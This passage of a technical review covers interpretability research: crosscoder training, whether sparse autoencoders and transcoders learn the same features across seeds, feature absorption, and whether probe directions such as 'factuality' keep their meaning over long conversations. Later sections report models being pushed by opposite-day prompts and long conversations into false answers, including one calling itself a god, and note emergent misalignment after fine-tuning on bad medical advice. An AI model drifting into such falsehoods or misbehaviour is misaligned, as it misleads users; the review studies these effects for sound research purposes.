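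Actual crosscoders looked much like this. On Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. The features wrote to nearly every layer, but their activations depended on only about two. The other layers may still have carried the same information, because a crosscoder needs to read it from only one layer.

Demou and colleagues then changed the training by mathematically tying together each feature's vectors at different layers. They also randomly hid layers from the encoder so that features could not rely on just one layer. Functional coherence roughly doubled. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of features that a language model judged to represent a meaningful concept rose from 405 to 3,319, out of 16,384. For example, one feature that drew on many layers represented US states and cities, and another that drew on a single layer detected digits. Demou and colleagues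 warn that the judge is not always reliable, and the main results come from one training run per setting.

The language models were the same before and after this change, but their features appeared to span two layers or four depending on how the researchers trained the crosscoder, so neither number is simply a property of the model. Hiding layers also rewards features for drawing on many layers, and the crosscoder trained without it classified texts better. CLT features read from one layer by design, so the functional score doesn't apply to them directly. But a CLT feature can have long decoder vectors at ten layers, and those vectors alone don't show whether it really spans all ten. To find out, a researcher would have to change the feature's write at one layer at a time in the original model and see whether the effects match.

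## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

The crosscoder features changed because Demou and colleagues changed the training method, but features can also change when the method stays the same. Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Researchers can therefore train two dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, and see how many features appear in both.

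### Comparing two dictionaries

A researcher first has to pair each feature in one run with a counterpart in the other. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Suppose two runs each learn three features in a two-dimensional space. Run A's directions lie at angles of 0, 60 and 180 degrees, and run B's at 170, 20 and 115 degrees. The similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
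|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.98 | 0.94 | −0.42 |
| A2 | −0.34 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| A3 | 0.98 | −0.94 | 0.42 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 2.49. The researcher then applies a similarity threshold to each pair, commonly 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees). Only A1 and A3 pass, so the shared fraction is two thirds.

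A simpler method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if two features have the same neighbour. A2 would then pair with B2, at 0.77, and all three features would count as shared. In real dictionaries the choice of method makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods' sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

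The similarity threshold matters more, because a feature that narrowly misses it may still have a recognisable counterpart in another run. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares dictionaries from three seeds, describes a feature that was most active in the same kind of text in all three, although its similarities across runs were only 0.65 and 0.79.

### How many features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

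When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token, overlapped less across runs than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

Frequently active features tended to recur, though there were exceptions. How easily a feature could be labelled was a poor guide to whether it would recur. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. But its closest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

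Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with 96 seeds, which let them estimate how often each individual feature reappears. They used the residual stream of GPT-2 and dictionaries of 16,384 features:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
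| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 dictionary is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Longer training made the TopK dictionaries more stable, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features mostly mentioned surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features recurred across seeds, but many still received descriptions that scored well. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a meaningless dictionary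 that would pass a labelling test.

Unstable features may sometimes be identifiable without retraining the dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six measurements from a single training run to predict whether a TopK feature will recur in other runs. The predictor carried over from the smallest Pythia model to larger ones, but it carried over much less well from short training runs to long ones. In that study, 15% of features were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion, so it is hard to compare the fractions of features shared by dictionaries that were trained differently.

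Some high scores may also reflect a shared starting point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between retrained SAEs for a multimodal model. More than 99.5% of the features had the same index in both runs. Independent random starts would almost never produce this, so the runs probably began from the same dictionary. If so, the test would show that training preserves features, which is easier than finding them again from scratch.

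### Seed tests on transcoders

Attribution graphs use transcoders, for which the evidence is more limited. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of per-layer TopK transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted two features as matching only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7.

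| Features in the dictionary | Features shared by both runs | Shared features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many features as the smallest but only a little over twice as many shared ones. About 2% of its features are shared, but these account for 14% of all activations.

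Many of the shared features were what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, meaning that their encoder and decoder directions both nearly matched those of a single MLP neuron in the model. The other features in their TopK transcoders often stayed similar to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. This would explain why another seed gives different ones. But in transcoders that use JumpReLU, a substantial number of features recurred without matching a neuron.

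No one seems to have published a test of whether cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the type of dictionary behind the Haiku graphs, learn the same features when trained from different random seeds. In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features resembled neurons less the more they wrote to later layers, though they describe this part of their work as preliminary. If resemblance to a neuron predicts stability in CLTs too, the features that write most to later layers, and so shorten paths most, would be the least likely to recur.

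### What changes with the size of the dictionary

Dictionaries that agree perfectly between seeds could still disagree between sizes. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that indicate a word's first letter. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 7112 responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to words starting with a capital "L". In cases like this, a classifier that uses both features typically has an F1 score 0.05 to 0.1 higher than a classifier that uses one. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Splitting of this kind does little harm, because a researcher can find both features and group them.

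Absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81, but on the word "short" it is inactive and feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but it is about five times as active, so it supplies a similar amount of first-letter information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, switching the feature off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the letter.

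The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is s + t. Two separate features reconstruct it with activations of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single unit-length feature along s + t needs one activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the single feature gives a lower training loss. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

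In feature absorption, a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to fire on some words it should cover because a more specific feature, such as one for "short", fires instead. "A is for Absorption" reports this in every language-model SAE tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. A graph for a prompt about "short" could therefore contain no "starts with S" node even though the model used the first letter.

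Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size of dictionary gives a definitive set of features. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). To test completeness, they added features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768. The 657 features without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

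Researchers tested whether features are atomic, meaning they can't be split into smaller features, by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

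The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that the parts lack. Leask and colleagues also studied only two small models. Still, the features of larger dictionaries are at least partly combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, so the level of detail in a circuit is partly the researcher's choice.

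### When only one decomposition is possible

Features are identifiable if the data determine them. Suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second. It is also the sum of the third and fourth. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so a limit of two active features does not rule out either one.

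The spark condition rules this out. A dictionary D meets it at sparsity k if, for any two lists of feature activations z and z′ with at most k non-zero entries each,

D z = D z′ only if z = z′

In other words, no activation vector has two different sparse descriptions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem about the dictionaries themselves. Suppose that two dictionaries of n features meet the condition and both rebuild the data perfectly with at most k active features. If the data include a suitable set of

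k · C(n, k)²

examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n, the two dictionaries must be the same apart from numbering and scale.

The formula gives about 940,000 examples for 16 features with three active at a time, and about 36 quadrillion for 16,384 features with only two active. Fewer can be enough in practice. On synthetic data with 16 features and three active, a TopK SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples.

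Language breaks the conditions in several ways. For example, if "short" (t) never occurs without "starts with S" (s), the data contain s and s + t but never t alone. A dictionary of s and t and a dictionary of s and s + t both meet the spark condition and reconstruct every example, so the data can't distinguish them because they include no case of t alone.

The theorem can hold for features that aren't perpendicular, but when many features are crowded into a few dimensions, each vector has several sparse descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 on nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

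Real training also falls short of perfect reconstruction, and different starting points can lead to different local optima. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that two runs can learn similar dictionaries and still assign different activations to the same text, so matching directions are not enough. The difference would affect circuit tracing, because the edges in a traced circuit depend on the activations.

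### Making agreement a goal

Song and colleagues think researchers should treat agreement between runs as a standard measure of quality, and that skeptics have given up on it too early. Their score is the average similarity of the best one-to-one pairing π:

PW-MCC = (1/n) max_π Σ_i |a_i · b_π(i)| / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_π(i)‖)

For the three-feature example, the score is 2.49 / 3 = 0.83, although only two thirds of the features were shared at the 0.7 threshold. The score is therefore not comparable with the fractions from Paulo and Belrose.

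On synthetic data, where the true features are known, the score depended on dictionary size. Dictionaries with twice as many features as necessary scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. With extra features, separate runs can learn different versions of the same feature. Dictionaries with a tenth of the necessary features scored lower on both comparisons, at 0.75 and 0.60.

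On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached 0.80. The rarest features averaged 0.51 and the most common 0.96. Close pairs also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, and the closest pairs averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 for the most distant.

Song and colleagues chose the training settings with the highest score, so their 0.80 reflects careful tuning rather than typical performance. They also found TopK dictionaries more consistent than standard L1 ones. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The studies differ in models, sizes, training settings and scores, and none of them establishes which difference explains the conflicting results.

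Measuring consistency shows researchers which labels they can reuse from one run to the next and which features depend on the seed. It requires at least one extra training run. By Ameisen and colleagues' estimate, training three cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B would take about 11,500 H100 hours. Consistent features can still be wrong, because two runs can both learn a "short" feature that absorbs "starts with S".

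An ensemble uses the extra runs to build a better dictionary. One version, which Gerasimov and colleagues attribute to Gadgil and colleagues, combines the features from several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues instead removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. It rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method removes much of the dependence on one seed, but it requires training the whole pool and favors common features, when a safety researcher might need a rare one. Some features also drifted towards less reproducible directions during the final training, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

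### Changing the model or using its neurons

Researchers can also build the language model so that they don't have to discover a dictionary afterwards, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. They could fix a set of directions in advance and train the model to express its activations in them. If the directions were perpendicular, the features wouldn't interfere. But the residual stream can have only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, and the CLT that Draye and colleagues trained has 32 times that many features per layer. The model would have to give up superposition or become much wider. Researchers would still have to find out what each direction came to mean.

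A weight-sparse transformer is trained with most of its weights set to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. A researcher can follow those connections without a dictionary. However, the restriction limits what a model of a given size can learn, and training a sparse model doesn't explain a model that already exists. A sparse model that gives the same answers as Haiku might reach them differently, so its circuits might not be a faithful account of Haiku's.

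For existing models, the simplest alternative is to build circuits from neurons, which are part of the model and so do not depend on a dictionary's training seed. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that in some settings these circuits are as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's own tests, a replacement model made from the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, predicted the original model's outputs better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

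At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at lower activations they were more often polysemantic. Neurons also miss fine detail. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was actually active on the phrase in 76% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

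As a compromise, Shabalin and Piotrowski also started a transcoder's encoder from neuron directions instead of random ones. This raised the share of features with encoders close to a neuron's from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction. Two such transcoders might agree largely because they started from the same neuron directions, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the data determine the features.

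### Can different features give the same circuit?

Individual features can change while the group they belong to stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run occupy nearly the same subspace as those of another. Suppose run A describes a plane in the residual stream with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and run B with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). A later feature reads the direction (0.5, 0.5), and the activation is (1, 2):

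| Run | Activations | Edges to the later feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 1.4 and 0.1 | 1.5 |

In run A the second feature matters most, and in run B almost everything comes from the first. A researcher who put each pair into a supernode would find the same total contribution. (In this small example the directions are still fairly close, but in a larger space none of them need match.)

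*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trains dictionaries on a model's unembedding matrix and uses them to find groups of related words, such as those that go with "bug" rather than "insect". A new run recovered 72% to 75% of the words that two earlier runs agreed on, but the full groups varied from run to run.

A claim about a traced circuit may therefore still hold with a different seed if it is about groups of features, such as "features for Texas lead to features for Austin". The subspace result does not guarantee this, because it concerns SAEs in GPT-2 and the researcher still has to choose corresponding groups in both runs, usually by hand and with labels that may differ. The group totals can also differ if a dictionary misses part of the information.

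The steps of a graph nearest the answer may also be easier to reproduce than those nearest the prompt. In graphs from all the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, neuron features made up roughly 40% or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers, but a third or less in early layers. A direct test would be to trace the Dallas prompt with two CLTs that differ only in their seeds, have different people group the features independently, and check whether both graphs predict "Sacramento" after the swap.

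## Does a feature keep its meaning when the context changes?

A feature's label may not fit a new text, even if the feature appears in several training runs. Most published graphs come from prompts of a sentence or two, but people also use language models in conversations many pages long.

Researchers noticed this problem well before circuit tracing. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early transformer, and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the last layer. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern was misleading, partly because any common collection of text covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. The researchers therefore recommended testing each label on several datasets. Ameisen and colleagues similarly draw example passages from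 several collections. This can reveal a label that fails in another kind of text, but may not reveal one that stops fitting halfway through a conversation.

### Measuring "factuality" in a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether a direction keeps its meaning over a single conversation. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, to predict whether an answer was factual.

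They first wrote yes/no questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and about what kind of system the model is. "Yes" was the factual answer to half of the questions, so a probe couldn't score well just by detecting the word "yes". They inserted each answer in turn, as if Gemma had given it, and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This gave them two activation vectors per question, regardless of which answer Gemma would have chosen.

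The probe was a logistic regression, which scores answer a to question q along one direction w:

φ(q, a) = wᵀ h(q, a) + b

The researchers trained it on 90% of these generic questions and kept the rest for testing. They summarised the results with a margin score, in which a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

The constant b cancels, and so does anything a conversation adds equally to both answers. For example, the researchers counted "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). If "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "no" later scores −1 and "yes" 1.5, it adds −2.5. A negative margin means the non-factual answers now score higher overall than the factual ones.

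### Why the training set includes opposite day

An early test showed that such a probe can mislead. The researchers trained it only on questions with no preceding conversation, then told Gemma that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. The prompt also included two examples of reversed answers. By the end, the probe scored false answers to new questions as more "factual" than true ones. A probe for ethical answers flipped in the same way, and the researchers reproduced both results with another model, Qwen3 14B.

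The likely reason is that in ordinary exchanges the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. Imagine that activations contain separate components for several properties of an answer:

| Setting | Answer | True | Called for | True in the speaker's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Factual | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | Non-factual | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Opposite day | Factual | 1 | −1 | 1 |
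| Opposite day | Non-factual | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the ordinary rows can use any of the three properties. Adding the opposite-day rows rules out "called for", so Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day versions of the questions in the training set for all their later experiments. But these rows do not separate "true" from "true in the speaker's view", because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers.

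### What flipped and what did not

The researchers then inserted two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They included the second because its questions have less disputable answers.

The margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions throughout both conversations, but it became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, so the direction now ranked the false answers as more factual. The researchers had chosen which layer to analyse partly by how well the probe classified generic questions during these conversations, which favours stability on those questions, but the contrast also appeared across the later layers.

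Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. These figures are the percentages of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
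| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The researchers got a similar result when they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma generate its own replies, so the flip did not depend on prewritten replies.

Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. In one test, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one about a civilisation inside the sun, which hardly moved the margin. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model moved it somewhat more.

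The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The researchers could not tell whether this difference was due to size itself or to the smallest model's weaker grasp of context.

They also tried steering with a different direction, fitted to predict a "yes" from the activations just before Gemma answers. Without a preceding conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push still made "yes" more likely.

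### Three explanations of the flip

The direction may never have tracked factual truth, only something that coincides with it in short exchanges. This clearly applies to the probe trained without opposite day. This explanation is less convincing for the later probe, which was trained to rank true answers above false ones even on opposite day, when Gemma answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, so it cannot simply be detecting the answer Gemma is about to give.

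Alternatively, the direction's meaning may have changed during the conversation. The main evidence against this is that generic questions kept their sign when the other questions flipped. If the direction had come to mean "false", both kinds of question should have flipped.

The steering result is the best evidence that a feature's meaning changed. If a feature's meaning depends on how the rest of the model uses it, a direction that promotes "yes" in one context and "no" in another has changed meaning. But the reversal occurred in only one of the two conversations. It also involved a different direction, read at a different token, so it doesn't show that the factuality direction changed in the same way.

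A third possibility is that the direction keeps one meaning, marking what is true for the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues find their results broadly consistent with this. In one test, they used a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. In another, they extended the chakras conversation by having the user ask the model to review its replies and the model criticise them. This moved the margin much of the way back, but not far enough to make it positive. Such quick reversals fit a change of role better than a lasting change in what the model has learned. The weak effect of stories also fits, because a model can write a story about a conscious machine without speaking as that machine.

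*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) complicates this explanation. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin. They wrote false statements that the figure would have believed, such as one about the luminiferous aether that scientists once thought carried light, and, for comparison, false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. They then scored both sets with a probe for truth.

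When given a description of a character, Llama always answered questions about its identity in character, but its truth scores moved very little. Statements the character would have believed scored somewhat higher than the matched statements but stayed on the false side. This held whether the researchers set up the role with a description or with a series of biographical questions and answers. Fine-tuning Llama on the character's answers moved the scores of the believed statements by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

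Playing a role is therefore not enough to flip a truth direction. One difference between the studies is that in the flipped conversations, the model's earlier replies had made claims about the same topic as the questions. The direction might track whether a statement is consistent with those replies, which is narrower than whether it is true for the model's role. The studies also used different models and probes, and Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. Where the statements were placed is probably not the main cause of the different results, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's reply.

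In another part of their study, the truth direction itself moved. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which made them behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A new probe trained on the altered Llama had a direction with a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 to the original. This change came from altering the model's weights, which a conversation does not do. But a researcher could apply the same check to conversations by training a new probe on questions asked late in a conversation and comparing its direction with the original.

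The results on generic questions stay stable, which suggests that the direction has a fixed meaning, at least for the factuality probe. If that meaning is "true for the role" or "consistent with my earlier replies", then "factuality" was the wrong name, and the role explanation is a specific case of misnaming. The evidence is not enough to tell which of these names is right, and whether the direction tracks truth in the world is a separate question.

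Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts because each conversation needed its own questions. They read the activations after the answer was in place, so they could not check whether the flipped representation caused Gemma to answer differently. Asking the question might itself have changed the role Gemma was playing. The researchers also did not find the mechanism behind the flip.

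### Words that take on new relations

The conversations changed how Gemma represented claims, and context can also change how a model represents single words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved from each word to a random neighbour, wrote down the words they visited, and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B. To continue the list, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

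For each word, the researchers averaged the activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They measured how well the averages fit the grid with the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low if neighbours have similar activations. If two neighbours move from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), the squared distance between them falls from 2 to 0.02. The energy could also reach zero if all the words had the same activation, but the words remained distinct in plots.

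As the list grew longer, the energy fell, and soon afterwards the model became much better at naming valid neighbours. The two main dimensions of the averaged activations came to resemble the grid. In another test, the researchers arranged words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" far apart. In layer 6 the representations of the two words were still close together, as one would expect from ordinary text, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides.

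The old meanings did not necessarily disappear. When the researchers put the days of the week in a new order, the ordinary weekly cycle still filled the two largest dimensions, and the new order appeared in the next two. Even so, the model followed the new order when given enough context. A feature for "the day after Monday" could therefore remain accurate while the model's answer depends on other dimensions. The plots for the unrelated words showed only the two largest dimensions, so the similarity between "apple" and "orange" may have survived in smaller ones.

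Models may not make much use of these new arrangements. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that the arrangements form as the context grows, though in some models they appear early and then degrade. It also finds that models have difficulty using them, for example when several tokens of instructions come between the list and the prediction. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples in the prompt can help. In its test, the model has to give a word two steps away on the grid, because a model can often find a direct neighbour by copying from the list. Finding a new arrangement in the activations therefore does not show that the model uses it to answer.

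### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

If the meaning of a word or claim depends on what came before, a dictionary should be able to take the earlier text into account. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are poorly suited to this because their training treats every token separately. The total loss is a sum with one sparsity penalty R(z_t) for each token t. In statistical terms, minimising such a sum amounts to assuming that the feature activations at different tokens are independent:

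P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λ R(z_t))

The same formula applies at every position, so it also assumes that the thousandth token needs about as many active features as the tenth.

Real activations don't behave this way. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them grew steadily with position in the text. The activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation.

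A dictionary that allows too few active features may have to switch between them abruptly. Suppose the activations are unit vectors on part of a circle, the dictionary has a direction every 10 degrees, and only one feature may be active. A vector at 4 degrees activates the feature at 0 degrees, while a vector at 6 degrees activates the feature at 10 degrees. The two vectors are nearly the same but share no active feature. If activations become richer as a conversation goes on, one feature could replace another even though the model's internal state has barely changed.

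The loss function doesn't penalise a feature for staying active over a whole passage, so an SAE can still learn such features. Variants that penalise activity, instead of allowing a fixed number of features per token, can use more features where the text requires them. The cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) used to make the Haiku graphs penalise activity in this way, though their loss also treats each token separately.

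As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues built Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts:

x_t = D z_pred,t + D z_new,t

An attention layer computes z_pred,t, the part of the activation that can be predicted from earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE then describes the remainder, z_new,t, with a few active features. Only the remainder has to be sparse and independent across tokens.

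The researchers trained the system on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs, but its predictable part matched the slowly changing component of the activations much more closely, scoring 0.75 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the standard SAEs. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens within the same event and different across events. In 1,000 chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's.

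The predictable part also correctly grouped the words in sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while standard SAEs tended to group them according to the misleading first reading. On the word-grid task, the predictable part showed the shape of the grid clearly, and standard SAEs showed it only partly. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the next prediction as expected for four of the nine words.

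These results show that standard SAEs can miss context that changes slowly, but not that the new method keeps labels accurate over a long conversation. The chats were only 350 tokens long and mostly contained a single exchange. The predictable part also has no limit on the number of active features, so it would be harder to turn into a small labelled graph. Training sometimes failed on Llama models until the researchers changed the sparsity rule, and the method worked less well in a late layer. Lubana and colleagues present the method as one possible design for a dictionary that accounts for time.

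### Does the architecture force meanings to stay fixed?

Another theory, from *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026), suggests that features should keep the same direction in every context because of how transformers are built. Layers only add to the residual stream, and the attention heads' OV circuits and the unembedding read it with the same matrices at every position and in every text.

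The argument concerns features that appear in more than one context and that a fixed linear reading can recover in all of them. Let f(c) be the feature's value in context c, and h(c) the activation. The requirement is that there is some vector w for which

wᵀ h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where g turns the feature's value into a number. If two contexts have the same value of f, then wᵀh must be the same in both. Their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So whatever the reader learns about f lies in a part of the space that doesn't depend on the context. If that part is a single direction d, then

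h(c) = α(c) d + η(c)

where η(c) is perpendicular to d. The direction is fixed, but the amount α(c) can vary.

The proof is simple because the requirement, that one fixed reading gives the right value in every context, already contains most of the conclusion. The conversation study tested whether any such reading exists for factuality. The theorem does not apply to a feature that the model encodes differently in different contexts. It still helps explain what heads read, because the weights do not change during a conversation, so a head that reads along one direction at the start still reads along it at the end.

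Saurez and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. For the first, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, using a non-linear network in place of its linear output matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in a typical run a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The probe succeeded in some other runs, where the model arranged the numbers in a circle. These results support the idea that a linear output encourages linear features, but they don't test whether a feature keeps its meaning when the context changes. Attention in this model also still copied information linearly.

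They also compared words with descriptions that don't contain them, such as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the word's activations were closer to those of descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 91.5% of attention heads for countries and 89.6% for emotions. When they used the word's direction to classify the descriptions, accuracy at the best head was 83% for five countries but only 52% for six emotions. In GPT-2 Small, accuracy on emotions was little better than chance even at the best head.

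The single label "Apple" worked about as well for both the fruit and the company as two separate labels did. The researchers conclude that both meanings are present at once and that context changes how strong each one is. This is good evidence that some directions carry over between short descriptions, especially in larger models. None of these tests followed a direction through a long conversation.

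The theorem and the conversation study therefore do not conflict. Suppose a head reads the direction (1, 0) throughout a conversation. At the start, the answer "no" to the question about qualia has the activation (2, 1), so the head reads 2. At the end, the same answer has the activation (−1, 3), so the head reads −1. The direction is the same, but the answer's position along it has changed. If the direction marks "true for the current role", the theorem would lead us to expect this change. If the direction is supposed to mean "factual" in both contexts, the theorem's requirement is not met, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

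The two would conflict only if someone took the theorem to show that a name chosen in short texts remains right in long ones. Saurez and colleagues also say that their result may not apply to features that control where heads attend, and a conversation could also change a model's answers by changing where heads attend.

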